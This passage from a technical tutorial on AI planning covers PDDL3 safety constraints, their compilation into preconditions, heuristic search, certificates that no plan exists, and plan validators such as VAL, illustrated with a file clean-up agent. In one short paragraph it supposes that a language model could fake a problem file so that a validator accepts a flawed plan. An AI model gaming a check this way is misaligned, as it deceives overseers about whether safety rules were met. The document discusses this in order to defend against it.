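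The constraint also exposes a missing `(on-disk f2)` in the problem file, an error that would otherwise only shorten the plan. Without that fact, `f2` is neither on the disk nor backed up in s₀, which violates the constraint and makes the task unsolvable, so someone has to find out why. A goal that requires deleting both `f1` and its backup is also unsolvable, as it should be if the owner wants to keep a copy.

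An `always` constraint can rule out a harmful plan only if the domain describes the harm. If the author of `empty-backup-drive` forgets to list the loss of the backups among its effects, every state in the plan satisfies the constraint. The constraint also fails to rule out losses that the predicates cannot express. For example, a tool that overwrites a file with an empty one leaves `on-disk` true. A planner can search for plans that break a rule, but only among the actions and effects that the domain describes.

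### Safety constraints in the 1990s

The safety constraint in the 1998 manual has almost the same form as the constraint above. It requires that every file either exists or has a copy on tape. But Ghallab and colleagues gave it a weaker meaning than `always`. A plan may break a safety constraint partway through, as long as the condition is true again at the end. A software robot could therefore delete a file and then write its contents from memory to tape, an order that `always` forbids. If the program crashed in between, the file would be lost.

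The 1998 version also forbids the agent only from creating new violations, so it doesn't have to repair those that existed beforehand. Under `always`, one file lost before the agent started makes every plan invalid, even a plan that never touches that file. An author who wants the 1998 behaviour in PDDL3 can list a fact such as `(protected ?f)` for each file that has a copy at the start, and apply the constraint only to those files. However, if the author omits a file's `protected` fact, the constraint won't protect that file.

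Daniel Weld, a member of the 1998 committee, had already worked on the problem with Oren Etzioni. Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics (a Call to Arms)*, started from Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human being. They expected society to reject autonomous agents unless researchers found a credible way to make them safe. They asked, among other things, how an agent should resolve a conflict between its goals and the need to avoid harm, and when it should stop a human from harming herself. They resolved the conflict by strictly ranking conditions that the agent must not disturb above its goals, and its goals above conditions that it should restore afterwards.

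### Preferences and their price

PDDL3 similarly distinguishes hard constraints, which every valid plan must satisfy, from preferences, which a plan may break for a penalty. An author turns a condition φ into a preference by writing `(preference name φ)`. A preference always counts as true when checking whether a plan is valid, so adding preferences can never make a task unsolvable. They only affect which valid plan is best.

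The expression `(is-violated name)` gives the number of preferences with that name that the plan fails to satisfy. The author multiplies this number by a weight and includes it in the plan metric, the quantity that the planner should minimise or maximise. Violation has no degrees, so a condition that fails for one step counts as much as one that fails throughout the plan. A preference in an action's precondition, however, counts once for each time the agent takes the action without satisfying it.

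The position of `forall` changes the count, as in these two versions of a wish to keep backups:

```
(forall (?f - file)
  (preference keep-backup (at end (backed-up ?f))))

(preference keep-backup
  (forall (?f - file) (at end (backed-up ?f))))
```

If four of ten files end up without a backup, the first version counts 4 violations and the second counts 1. Under the second version, once one backup is gone, purging the other nine backups adds no violations.

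Gerevini and Long illustrate the weights with a working day in which three jobs must be done. The worker would also like to take a coffee break (2 penalty points if this doesn't happen), to take it when others take theirs (4 points), and to finish reviewing a paper (1 point). Each hour of work adds 5 penalty points.

| Plan | Hours | Coffee break | Review | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | None | Not done | 20 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 27 |
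| 2 | 8 | With the others | Done | 40 |
| 3 | 6 | Alone | Done | 30 + 4 = 34 |

The plan that ignores all three preferences scores best. Together they are worth 7 points, less than an hour and a half of work, so saving that much time outweighs satisfying them.

A rule that protects something irreplaceable should therefore be hard. If the clean-up had only a preference for keeping a copy, a planner would break it whenever doing so improved the rest of the metric by more than the preference's weight, and the plan would still be valid. Raising the weight does not fully solve this because, as Gerevini and Long note, it would have to exceed any value the rest of the metric could reach, which the author may not be able to determine. They offer a metric that counts a total time T as 1 − 1/T, which keeps the time term below 1 so that one violation always outweighs it. This works only if every plan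 takes at least one unit of time, because for shorter times 1 − 1/T becomes negative and can offset the violation.

Preferences suit rules, such as keeping the newest file or asking for all approvals at once, that the owner would give up for a good enough reason. They are also useful where rules may conflict, because no plan exists if two hard constraints cannot both hold. The owner usually wants that outcome for a safety rule, since the agent then has to stop and ask, but it is a nuisance when both rules are matters of convenience.

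### Turning constraints into preconditions

Few planners accept hard trajectory constraints directly. *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3* (Gerevini and Long) reports that the 2006 competition focused on soft goals and constraints. *Deterministic Planning in the Fifth International Planning Competition* (Gerevini and Saetti, 2009) still listed handling hard constraints among the open problems. Much of the later work therefore uses compilation, in which a program rewrites the task as an ordinary one without constraints, so that any planner that supports the resulting features can solve it.

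Bonassi, Gerevini and colleagues (2021), in *On Planning with Qualitative State-Trajectory Constraints in PDDL3 by Compiling them Away*, do this with a compiler called TCORE. It relies on regression, which means working out what must be true before an action for a given condition to be true after it. For the condition "`f1` is on the disk or backed up", regression gives:

| Action | What must be true beforehand | What TCORE adds to the precondition |
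|---|---|---|
| `(back-up f1)` | Nothing, since the action creates a backup | Nothing |
| `(request-approval f1)` | The condition itself | Nothing, since the action cannot change it |
| `(delete f1)` | `(backed-up f1)` | Nothing new, since `delete` already requires it |
| `(purge-backup f1)` | `(on-disk f1)` | `(on-disk f1)` |

The compiler thus finds the precondition missing from `purge-backup`. It would also have added `(backed-up f1)` to the preconditions of `delete` if it had been missing there.

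Other constraints depend on the past, so TCORE adds facts that record it. For "backed up before deletion", it adds a fact meaning that a backup of `f1` has ever existed. `back-up` makes this fact true, and `delete` requires it. For a `sometime` constraint, it adds a fact that becomes true once the condition has held, and makes that fact part of the goal. `sometime-after` works similarly, except that the fact becomes false again whenever the condition must be met again.

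Bonassi and colleagues use this difference to split the constraints into two groups. Once a plan has broken an `always`, `at-most-once` or `sometime-before` constraint, no later action can repair it, so the compiled preconditions block the action that would break it. A `sometime` or `sometime-after` constraint may still come true later, so the compiler can only check it at the end. The same division applies to programs that enforce rules on each call.

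The compiled task has a solution exactly when the original does. Bonassi and colleagues tested planners on 416 tasks based on the 2006 competition, allowing half an hour for each. The planner LAMA solved 311 tasks after compilation with TCORE and 235 with an older compilation method for LTL. OPTIC, a planner that handles the constraints directly, solved 228, and two other such planners solved 143 and 50. TCORE did badly in one domain, about buying goods at several markets, where it solved 22 of 98 tasks against 58 for the older LTL method. TCORE must first replace all variables with objects, and it did not finish this step for many of those tasks. Bonassi and colleagues built the constraints from plans that already satisfied them, so every task had a solution. The results therefore do not measure how quickly a planner can show that a safety rule leaves no valid plan.

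The 2024 paper extends the method to numbers and timed constraints. For example, if a backup drive must always keep more than 10 gigabytes free, regression gives each two-gigabyte backup the precondition that more than 12 gigabytes are free. For timed constraints, the compiler adds a counter that goes up by one with each action. The improved compiler solved 351 of 512 tasks, and OPTIC solved 71. OPTIC could not handle 192 of the tasks because of the form of their goals, but the improved compiler still solved 190 of the other 320.

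Replacing variables with objects can make a small domain huge. *Two Constraint Compilation Methods for Lifted Planning* (Mantenoglou, Bonassi and colleagues, 2025) avoids this with two compilers that work on the action schemas themselves. LiftedTCORE uses a form of regression that works with variables. LCC uses no regression and gives every action the same additional conditions and effects, which block all further actions once a plan has broken a constraint. Because LCC detects a violation one step late, it needs a final action, `fin`, to check the last state. In the clean-up, LCC would allow `(purge-backup f1)` and then block `fin`. This makes no difference during planning, because the planner discards the plan. But if someone used the compiled preconditions to check an agent's real tool calls, LiftedTCORE's would block the purge, while LCC's would detect the violation only after the last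 copy was gone.

LAMA solved similar numbers of the 280 new tasks with LCC (246), TCORE (245) and LiftedTCORE (238). The older LTL compiler could not process 80 of the tasks. On the other 200, LAMA solved 158 with it and 173 with either LCC or TCORE. The compiled tasks had 7 or 8 actions on average with the new methods, LCC and LiftedTCORE, and about 21,000 with TCORE. A person can read through eight actions to check how a rule was compiled. Compilation took well under a tenth of a second with the new methods and about five seconds with TCORE. For tasks with hundreds of constraints, TCORE was the best choice because the new methods add so many conditions to each schema that the planner slows down.

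### Constraints on the actions themselves

Two different actions can lead to the same states. Suppose the domain has separate schemas `delete-approved` and `delete-temporary`, and `f1` is both approved and temporary. Both actions remove `f1` from the disk and change nothing else, so a condition on states cannot distinguish them. If the owner wants every deletion of `f1` to use `delete-approved`, the constraint has to refer to the action.

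The 2022 paper by Bonassi and colleagues applies the PDDL3 operators to actions, so `(sometime-before a b)` means that the agent may take action a only after taking action b. The paper also adds `always-next`, for an action that must immediately follow another, and `pattern`, for a series of actions in a given order with others allowed in between. Its compiler, PAC-C, adds facts that record which relevant actions have occurred, without changing the number of steps in a plan.

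Bonassi and colleagues tested action constraints meant to help the planner rather than to protect anything, which made them close to the "advice" that the 1998 committee had kept out of PDDL. One constraint limited the planner to lifting each crate at most once. LAMA solved 135 of 160 tasks without the constraints and 152 with them. The same knowledge could be expressed as PDDL3 state constraints in only three of the five domains. On the 100 tasks in those three domains, LAMA solved 75 without constraints, 86 with state constraints and 92 with action constraints.

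Such constraints are convenient for an agent whose actions are tool calls because they use tool names and do not depend on how the author described the state. They can also leave the same gap as preconditions, since a rule that forbids `purge-backup` does not cover `empty-backup-drive` when someone adds it later. Listing the permitted actions instead avoids this. In this language, `(always φ)` means that every action in the plan must be one of those in φ, so a new action stays forbidden until someone adds it to φ.

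## How a planner finds a plan or shows that none exists

A compiler first turns any trajectory constraints the planner cannot handle into ordinary preconditions and goals. The planner then reads the resulting domain and problem files. Most modern planners search forward from the initial state. They work out which states the allowed actions lead to and continue from those until one satisfies the goal.

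### From two files to a plan

For the clean-up with two files, a forward search goes like this:

1. Parse the domain and problem files.
2. Fill in the objects, which gives 6 ground actions. Planning researchers call this step grounding.
3. Put the initial state on a list of states to examine.
4. Take a state from the list. If it satisfies the goal, go to step 6.
5. Otherwise apply every ground action that the state allows. Add each resulting state to the list unless it has come up before, and record which state and action led to it. Return to step 4, or stop without a plan if the list is empty.
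6. Follow the records from the goal state back to the initial state. Read forwards, the actions on this path are the plan.

The initial state allows four actions, since the agent can back up either file or request approval for either. The search adds the four resulting states to the list. In the state where `f1` has a backup, `(back-up f1)` is still allowed, but it changes nothing, so the planner discards the resulting state.

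If the planner takes states from the list in the order it found them, it first examines all states one step away from the start, then all states two steps away, and so on. The clean-up has 25 reachable states, with 1, 4, 6, 6, 5, 2 and 1 of them at distances 0 to 6. Only the state at distance 6 satisfies the goal, so the planner examines it last. With ten files, the planner would go through all 9,765,625 reachable states before it found a 30-step plan.

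Grounding can also take a lot of time and memory. An action with three parameters and a hundred possible objects for each has a million ground versions, and in a specification of an agent's tools, each combination of tool and arguments is a separate ground action. *LeanPlan* (Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues, 2026) describes a common remedy, which is to skip ground actions with a precondition that is false at the start and that no action can change. If only two of a hundred files are temporary and no action changes that, the planner creates `delete-temporary` only for those two.

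### Estimating the distance to the goal

To avoid examining every state, planners use a heuristic, a function that estimates the cost of reaching the goal from a given state, and examine promising states first. Every action in the clean-up costs 1, so the cost is the number of steps.

Many heuristics use the delete relaxation, a simplified version of the task in which actions never remove a fact. Facts then only accumulate, and a short calculation finds which ones the agent could ever make true. A negative goal such as `(not (on-disk f1))` can never become true if nothing removes `on-disk`, so the planner defines an opposite fact, `(off-disk f1)`, and makes `delete` add it.

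Each fact p then gets a cost, calculated from the current state s:

- h(p) = 0 if p is true in s;
- otherwise h(p) is the smallest value of cost(a) + h(pre(a)) over all actions a that add p.

The cost of a set of facts, such as a precondition or the goal, can be the cost of its most expensive member or the sum over all its members. The first choice gives the max estimate, which Dold, Helmert and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning*, define in this way, and the second gives the additive estimate. In the initial state of the clean-up the calculation is:

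| Fact or facts | Max estimate | Additive estimate |
|---|---|---|
| `(on-disk f1)` | 0 | 0 |
| `(backed-up f1)` | 1 | 1 |
| `(approved f1)` | 1 | 1 |
| `(off-disk f1)` | 1 + max(0, 1, 1) = 2 | 1 + (0 + 1 + 1) = 3 |
| Goal: `(off-disk f1)` and `(off-disk f2)` | max(2, 2) = **2** | 3 + 3 = **6** |

The shortest plan has 6 steps. The max estimate is too low because it counts only the longest chain of steps that depend on one another, as if the agent could do everything else at the same time. The additive estimate is exact here only because no step serves two purposes. If a single request covered both files, the shortest plan would have 5 steps, but the additive estimate would still be 6 because it would count the request twice.

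Ignoring delete effects can also make the estimate leave out necessary steps. Suppose the domain includes `purge-backup` and the owner wants `f1` deleted with no backup left. The agent has to back up the file, get approval, delete the file and purge the backup, which takes 4 steps. But `f1` has no backup at the start, and in the relaxed task that stays true even after the agent makes one. The additive estimate is therefore 3, because it omits the purge.

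### Any plan or a cheapest plan

Some planners return the first plan they find, which is called satisficing planning. Others return a plan with the lowest total action cost, which is called optimal planning.

The usual method for optimal planning is A\*, an algorithm from 1968. It always takes the state with the lowest g + h from its list of waiting states, where g is the cost of the cheapest known path to the state and h is the heuristic's estimate of the remaining cost. A\* returns a cheapest plan if the heuristic is admissible, meaning that it never overestimates. When A\* takes a goal state with cost C off the list, g + h is at least C for every state still waiting. Since h never exceeds the true remaining cost, no plan through those states can cost less than C.

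The max estimate is admissible and the additive estimate is not, so of the two, only the max estimate guarantees that A\* finds an optimal plan. However, the search takes longer than with the additive estimate. In the clean-up, A\* with the max estimate works out the successors of 19 states before it reaches the goal, compared with 24 for a search without any estimate. With the additive estimate, A\* needs only 6 if it breaks ties in favour of the lower estimate.

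An estimate written for one domain can be both admissible and accurate. For the clean-up, the estimate could be the total number of steps still missing, out of three for each file on the disk. Pereira and colleagues prove such an estimate admissible by showing that it is 0 in every goal state and that no action lowers it by more than the action's cost. The count meets both conditions, because each action completes at most one missing step. If the count starts at 6, a plan therefore needs at least 6 actions.

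Pereira and colleagues had a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, write an estimate of this kind and a proof for each of thirteen domains. The proofs are in Lean, a programming language in which a small trusted program checks proofs about code. They then compared their planner with Scorpion, a leading optimal planner, on 1,170 tasks with a five-minute limit per task.

| Planner and estimate | Tasks solved |
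|---|---|
| Scorpion, no estimate | 166 |
| Scorpion, recommended estimates | 272 |
| LeanPlan, estimates from the language model | 348 |

More than half of LeanPlan's lead comes from one domain, in which a worker walks down a one-way path, collects spanners that each work once, and tightens nuts at the end. The generated estimate marks a state as a dead end when the spanners in hand and those still ahead are too few for the loose nuts. Scorpion solved more tasks than LeanPlan in five of the thirteen domains. The best planner tested left 70% of the tasks unsolved.

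An agent rarely needs a provably optimal plan, but the choice between a satisficing and an optimal planner affects what a plan may contain. A satisficing planner can return a valid plan with pointless steps, such as purging a backup after deleting the file. An optimal planner never includes a pointless step that has a positive cost.

### Fast Downward and LAMA

Many current planners, including Scorpion, build on Fast Downward. Helmert (2011), in *The Fast Downward Planning System*, divides it into translation, knowledge compilation and search. Fast Downward won the track for satisficing planning without numbers or durations at the 2004 competition.

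The translation step looks for facts that exclude one another. In Helmert's example, cars and a truck deliver parcels in two cities. Each parcel can be at one of seven places or in one of four vehicles, so eleven facts describe its location. Eleven true-or-false facts have 2,048 combinations, most of which put the parcel in several places at once. Fast Downward replaces the eleven facts with one variable that has eleven values. In the clean-up, each file gets one variable with the values `on-disk` and `off-disk`.

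The planner next analyses how the variables depend on one another. For example, a parcel can move only if a vehicle is in the right place, but a vehicle can move wherever the parcels are. Fast Downward's original heuristic uses these dependencies to split the task into small problems and adds up the costs of solving them. Later versions also include estimates made by ignoring deletions. The search can combine several heuristics, so that the planner still makes progress with one if another is misleading. It can also prioritise actions that a heuristic marks as useful.

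LAMA, the planner that solved most of the compiled tasks in the constraint experiments, is built on Fast Downward. The subtitle of *The LAMA Planner* (2014) indicates that it combines landmarks with "anytime" planning. A landmark is a fact that every plan must make true at some point. The clean-up has six that are not true at the start: a backup, an approval and a deletion for each file. Counting these missing landmarks gives another estimate of 6. "Anytime" means that LAMA first looks for any plan, then uses the remaining time to look for lower-cost ones. This suits an agent that has to act soon, because it can use the best plan found when time runs out.

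### What a returned plan guarantees

A forward search follows only allowed actions and returns a plan only when it reaches a state that satisfies the goal, so every plan it returns is valid if the program is correct. A poor heuristic can slow the search or lead to a less efficient plan, but it cannot make the plan invalid. A language model that writes a plan directly may include forbidden actions or miss the goal.

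For a planner to be correct, its parser, grounding and search must all be correct. Unlike most planner developers, Pereira and colleagues proved in Lean that every plan their search returns is valid for the ground task. They state that the proofs do not check the parser, their formal definition of what PDDL means, or Lean's own proof checker, compiler and runtime. They also ran the validator VAL on every plan from their experiments, and it accepted them all.

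Even a correct planner tests the goal only against states it computes from the specification. When it finds `(off-disk f1)` in one of those states, the actual disk may differ. Pereira and colleagues found an example in a task from the 2023 competition about robots that paint floor tiles. The initial state listed a tile as clear although a robot stood on it, so a valid plan could send a second robot onto the same tile. They found the error because their planner checks extra assumptions about each task before it uses an estimate. The organisers have since corrected the file.

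### Why some tasks defeat every planner

Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, proved that deciding whether a STRIPS task has a plan is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems a program can solve using memory that grows at most polynomially with the size of the input, however long it takes.

Planning belongs to this class because a program can search for a plan without storing it. To check whether a state t is reachable from a state s in at most 2ᵏ steps, the program tries every state m as the halfway point and checks whether m is reachable from s, and t from m, in at most 2ᵏ⁻¹ steps each. It splits each half in the same way until only single steps remain. With n facts there are 2ⁿ states, so n rounds of halving are enough, and the program stores only a few states for each round. The running time is enormous because the program tries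 all 2ⁿ states as halfway points in every round.

"Complete" means that every other problem in PSPACE can be rewritten as a planning task in polynomial time. A planner that was fast on all tasks could therefore be used to solve all of these problems quickly. Most computer scientists believe no such planner exists, although nobody has proved it.

Plans can also be extremely long. For example, twenty facts can serve as the digits of a binary number, where a digit is on if its fact is true, and all are off at the start. Each digit has an action that turns it on and turns all lower digits off. The action is allowed only if the digit is off and all lower digits are on. The agent can then only count upwards, and it needs 1,048,575 steps to reach the state in which all twenty digits are on. With forty digits, it would need about a trillion.

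Bylander's result is about the hardest tasks, and many practical ones are far easier. A clean-up plan has three steps per file, and an estimate that counts the missing steps guides the search directly to the plan. The delete relaxation is also easy, since facts that never disappear only have to be reached once. But if the common belief is right, no general planner can be guaranteed to answer every task in reasonable time. Anyone who builds a planner into an agent therefore has to limit its time and memory and decide what the agent does when the planner reaches a limit.

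Authors can make the planner's search easier by keeping the problem file small. Each extra file listed in the clean-up multiplies the number of reachable states by five, even if that file does not appear in the goal. Some planners, including LeanPlan, remove actions that cannot influence the goal, but it is safer not to depend on this.

### Three possible outcomes

A planner can return a plan, report that no plan exists, or run out of time or memory before determining whether one exists. If an agent's software treats this last outcome as proof that the task is impossible, the owner may relax a safety rule that was not preventing the task.

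Removing the `back-up` action from the clean-up makes the task unsolvable, because `delete` requires a backup and no other action creates one. The agent can only request approvals, so the search finds four states, one for each combination of approvals for the two files. None satisfies the goal, and with no states left to explore, the planner reports that no plan exists. With ten files there would be 1,024 such states.

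A heuristic can show that no plan exists without any search. In the relaxed task no action adds `(backed-up f1)`, so its heuristic value is infinite, and so are the values of `(off-disk f1)` and the goal. Eriksson, Röger and Helmert (2017), in *Unsolvability Certificates for Classical Planning*, note that the common delete-relaxation heuristics all give an infinite value for exactly the same states. An infinite value is reliable because it occurs only if the goal is unreachable even when actions delete no facts, but for the same reason these heuristics miss many dead ends.

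They miss the one in the owner's contradictory request from the previous section, for instance. The owner wants `f1` and its backup gone, but a constraint requires at least one copy at every moment. After compilation, `purge-backup` requires the file to be on the disk. The constraint makes the task unsolvable, but the additive estimate stays at 3, and the planner has to go through all five reachable states to find that no plan exists.

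A planner is complete if it would find a plan whenever one exists, given enough time and memory. Some planners are incomplete. For example, a planner that never fills two parameters of an action with the same object may miss a plan, so its report that no plan exists is not proof. Programming errors can have the same effect. Eriksson and colleagues mention that researchers have published several flawed methods for skipping redundant orders of actions. To deter guessing, the organisers of a 2016 competition on unsolvable tasks disqualified a planner from a whole domain if it wrongly declared any task in that domain unsolvable.

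### Certificates that no plan exists

Anyone can check a plan by stepping through it, but a bare report that no plan exists offers nothing to check. Eriksson and colleagues therefore modified Fast Downward to produce a certificate of unsolvability, which a separate program can verify. The certificate describes a set of states with three properties:

- the initial state is in the set;
- no goal state is in the set;
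- every action allowed in a state of the set leads to a state that is also in the set.

A planner can show that a task has no plan by finding a set of states that contains the initial state, contains no goal state, and has no action leading out of it. Any plan would start inside this set and stay there, so it could not reach the goal. Such a set exists for every unsolvable task, because the set of reachable states has all three properties.

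The set may also contain states that the agent can never reach, which often makes the set easier to describe. For the clean-up without `back-up`, the condition "`f1` is on the disk and has no backup" is enough. It is true at the start and false in every goal state. Only `(delete f1)` could take `f1` off the disk, and it requires a backup that no action can create. The condition covers 16 of the 64 conceivable states, but the checker can test each action against the condition instead of listing them. The condition also stays the same however many files there are.

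For the contradictory request, the constraint can serve as the certificate. "`f1` is on the disk or backed up" is true at the start and false in every goal state, and no action changes it from true to false. `delete` requires a backup and leaves it in place, `purge-backup` requires the file on the disk and leaves it there, and the other two actions remove nothing. The checker can therefore confirm that no sequence of allowed actions, however long, loses the last copy, provided the domain describes the actions correctly.

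With the first certificates, a planner that used several heuristics could not always combine their reasons in one certificate, and if a certificate was invalid, it was hard to see why. *A Proof System for Unsolvable Planning Tasks* (Eriksson, Röger and Helmert, 2018) replaced the single set with a proof in small steps. Each step establishes that no plan can pass through certain states, for example because every action there leads back to the same states or to states that an earlier step ruled out. The task is unsolvable once the proof rules out the initial state, and if a step fails, a checker can identify it.

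The next table shows the computing resources both methods used on 702 unsolvable tasks in 2017 and 697 in 2018. The planner had 30 minutes for each task and the checker had four hours. Merge-and-shrink is a heuristic that groups states together and measures distances in the resulting smaller space. Clause learning is a search that uses each dead end to identify combinations of facts that make the goal unreachable.

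| Method of proving unsolvability | Certificates | Solved without certificate | Solved with certificate | Certificate confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A\*, max estimate | 2017 | 212 | 136 | 123 |
| A\*, max estimate | 2018 | 211 | 168 | 167 |
| A\*, merge-and-shrink | 2017 | 223 | 191 | 155 |
| A\*, merge-and-shrink | 2018 | 230 | 191 | 184 |
| Clause learning | 2018 | 385 | 386 | 383 |

With the max estimate, the planner decided over a third fewer tasks in 2017 when it had to produce certificates, and a fifth fewer in 2018. With clause learning, the reduction was negligible. In the first column of results, the planner using the max estimate left about 490 tasks undecided.

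During the experiments, the checker at first rejected the clause-learning planner's proofs in two domains. These rejections led Eriksson and colleagues to find that the planner computed a stronger variant of the heuristic its developers had published, one that used additional knowledge. The proofs became valid once they included that knowledge.

Wang and Abdulaziz (2025), in *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems*, point out that in the worst case certificates grow exponentially with the size of the task, unless NP and PSPACE, two complexity classes that most researchers believe to be different, are the same. Their size also depends heavily on their form. For one task in the 2018 experiments, the old method needed 19.2 gigabytes and the new one 60 kilobytes.

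A certificate for the ground task also does not show that the grounding was correct. If a faulty grounder left out `(back-up f2)`, the planner could produce a correct proof about the wrong task. Van Caudenberg, Cantero and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Certifying Grounder*, call this a "trust gap" and close it with a grounder that records a checkable proof of each step. Their grounder works on first-order logic, so PDDL would need its own version.

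Dold and colleagues extended the idea to certificates that no plan has a lower cost than the one returned. The set then contains pairs of a state and the cost so far, and any pair with a goal state must have at least the cost of the returned plan. For the clean-up, the set could contain all pairs in which the cost is at least the number of completed steps and every deleted file has a backup and an approval. Each action completes at most one step and costs 1, so the agent cannot leave this set, and any pair in it with both files deleted has a cost of at least 6. According to Dold and colleagues' analysis, writing such a certificate slows A\* down by at most a constant factor for the heuristics they studied.

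A valid certificate settles whether a plan exists, but the owner also needs to know what to change. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) argues that certificates and proofs of unsolvability do not help people understand why a task has no solution. In the clean-up, the owner can see from the condition on `f1` that a way to make backups is missing, but would get no such hint from a certificate that fills gigabytes.

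## Checking a plan, and what checks show about language models

A validator checks a finished plan the same way whether a planner, a person or a language model wrote it, so researchers also use validators to measure how well language models plan.

### Replaying a plan

A validator goes through the plan once, from start to finish:

1. Parse the files and the plan. Take the initial state as the current state, and test any `always` constraints in it.
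2. Take the next step of the plan, look up its action schema and fill in the objects. Reject the plan if no such action exists, or if the objects have the wrong number or type.
3. Test the precondition in the current state. If part of it is false, reject the plan and report the step and the false condition.
4. Remove and add the facts in the action's effect, which gives the new current state.
5. Test the trajectory constraints, and reject the plan if it has broken one that no later action can repair, such as `always`.
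6. After the last step, test the goal and any constraints that are still open. Accept the plan only if they all hold.

Suppose the disk holds one file, `f1`, with no backup and no approval. The goal is to delete it, and a constraint requires `f1` to be on the disk or backed up at every moment. The validator accepts this plan:

| Step | Precondition | Facts afterwards | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
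| (start) | | `on-disk` | Holds |
| 1. `(back-up f1)` | `on-disk` is true | `on-disk`, `backed-up` | Holds |
| 2. `(request-approval f1)` | `on-disk` is true | `on-disk`, `backed-up`, `approved` | Holds |
| 3. `(delete f1)` | `on-disk`, `backed-up` and `approved` are true | `backed-up`, `approved` | Holds |

A faulty plan leaves out the request:

| Step | Precondition | Facts afterwards | Constraint |
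|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | `on-disk` | Holds |
| 1. `(back-up f1)` | `on-disk` is true | `on-disk`, `backed-up` | Holds |
| 2. `(delete f1)` | `on-disk` and `backed-up` are true, **`approved` is false** | The validator stops | |

The validator reports that step 2 fails because `(approved f1)` is false. A test of only the outcome would accept this plan, because deleting `f1` achieves the goal and the backup satisfies the constraint.

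Checking a plan takes far less computation than finding one. To check the 30-step plan for ten files, the validator looks up 50 facts for the preconditions and 10 for the goal, and makes 30 changes to the state. A search in order of distance goes through nearly ten million states to find that plan. The validator also avoids most of the grounding, because it fills in objects only for the actions in the plan.

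Checking still takes more work as the plan gets longer. For the twenty-digit counter from the previous section, a validator has to replay over a million steps. Rejecting one plan does not rule out the others, so a validator cannot show that a task is unsolvable. Showing that requires a certificate that no plan exists.

### VAL and its repair advice

VAL, the best-known validator for PDDL, began as a tool for the 2002 planning competition, where planners produced several thousand plans. Howey, Long and Fox (2004), in *VAL*, also wanted it to settle what PDDL means. They argued that few people read a formal definition in full detail, but anyone can run a small plan through a validator and see what happens. Even a proof that a planner is sound depends on how its developers understood PDDL, so two planners proved sound could disagree about the same plan. Descriptions of PDDL differ on the order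 of effects, for instance, and VAL removes facts before it adds any.

In its simplest mode, VAL reports only that a plan failed. A more detailed mode names the failed actions, which is still of limited use if a precondition is long and only one part of it is false. Howey and colleagues therefore added repair advice, which VAL derives from the form of the precondition:

- For a missing fact, the advice is to make it true.
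- For an `and`, it is to fix every part that is false.
- For an `or`, it is to fix at least one part.
- For a comparison between quantities, it is to satisfy the comparison, and VAL reports their current values.

For the faulty plan above, VAL's advice is to make `(approved f1)` true before step 2. If the precondition were `(or (approved ?f) (temporary ?f))`, the advice would be to make either `(approved f1)` or `(temporary f1)` true.

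The advice does not cover which action to add or whether that action would interfere with the rest of the plan. In the worst case, working this out is as hard as planning. Howey and colleagues automated the repair where the choice was clear, for example because only one action could produce the missing fact, and left the choice to a person when there were several options. In the clean-up, only `request-approval` produces `approved`, so the repair is to insert that action before the deletion.

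A language model advised to make `(approved f1)` or `(temporary f1)` true might submit a new problem file that falsely lists `f1` as temporary. The validator would then accept the plan. Developers can prevent this by having a separate program write the initial state, so that the agent can change only the plan.

Howey and colleagues used VAL in planning the operations of Beagle 2, a Mars lander. People wrote the plans by hand, partly because some goals were too political or ambiguous to express in a planning language. They would run a plan through VAL, read the advice and try again.

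### Plans with durations and changing quantities

VAL checks a plan with durations by splitting each lasting action into a start and an end, which it treats as instantaneous actions. It also tests the conditions that must hold between them. Suppose `f1` has approval and an old backup, and the plan starts a new ten-minute backup at minute 0 and deletes `f1` at minute 5. The old backup lets the deletion meet its precondition, but the new backup requires `f1` to stay on the disk for all ten minutes, so VAL rejects the plan.

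If quantities change continuously, checking a plan at a few moments may not be enough. One of Howey and colleagues' examples is the condition t⁴ − 3t + 1 > 0 for all times t between 0 and 3. The expression is 1 at t = 0 and 73 at t = 3, but it is −1 at t = 1, so the condition fails. VAL has to find every point where the expression crosses zero. The charge of Beagle 2's battery had to stay above a minimum, and to check this VAL also had to solve differential equations describing how the charge changed. This is possible only for certain kinds of functions. In 2004, VAL handled polynomials and some exponential functions, and Howey and colleagues were experimenting with numerical approximations for others.

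VAL later gained support for PDDL3, which includes trajectory constraints, and for PDDL+, according to King's College London's *VAL is 'The Automatic Validation Tool For PDDL, including PDDL3 and PDDL+'*.

### Checking the checker

A validator is also a program, and a mistake in it could let a harmful plan through. *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions* (Abdulaziz and Lammich, 2018) reports such mistakes in two existing tools. VAL, which is written in C++ and optimised for speed, sometimes confused facts that differed only in their spacing. It mistook `(P O AOB)` for `(P OA OB)`, so it could accept a plan with a false precondition. In the clean-up, it could likewise mistake a copy of file `f` on drive `fd` for a copy of file `ff` on drive `d`. VAL also rejected some valid plans that contained an action without a precondition, and it crashed on 111 competition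 tasks.

The other tool, INVAL, follows the definition of PDDL more closely but is much slower. With its type checker on, it ran forever on domains whose types formed a cycle. Abdulaziz and Lammich reported all these errors to the tools' developers, who may have fixed them since. Apart from the crashes, none of the errors had shown up on the competition tasks, so years of testing on those tasks would not have revealed them.

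Abdulaziz and Lammich built their own validator, starting with a definition of a valid plan in Isabelle/HOL, a proof-checking program similar to Lean. The definition takes 50 lines, while the corresponding part of VAL takes 224 lines of code. They then wrote an efficient checking program and proved that it accepts a plan exactly when the problem is well formed and the plan meets the definition. Isabelle generated the executable code from that program.

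The proof doesn't cover the parser or the command-line interface, and users still have to trust that the 50 lines define PDDL's meaning correctly. To make mistakes in this definition less likely, Abdulaziz and Lammich proved several properties that it should have. For example, carrying out a well-formed plan never produces a fact with an undeclared predicate or an object of the wrong type.

The verified validator was not much slower than VAL. In 24 of 27 competition domains, every check took at most 0.12 seconds. Its slowest check overall took about 5 seconds, while INVAL's slowest took 51 seconds. It supports every feature the clean-up domain uses, but not durations, quantified conditions, conditional effects or trajectory constraints. To use it with the rule that a copy must always exist, an owner can turn the rule into a precondition, as a compiler like TCORE does, but must then also trust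 that the conversion is correct. *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning* (Abdulaziz and Koller, 2022) extended the approach to plans with durations.

### Early tests of language models

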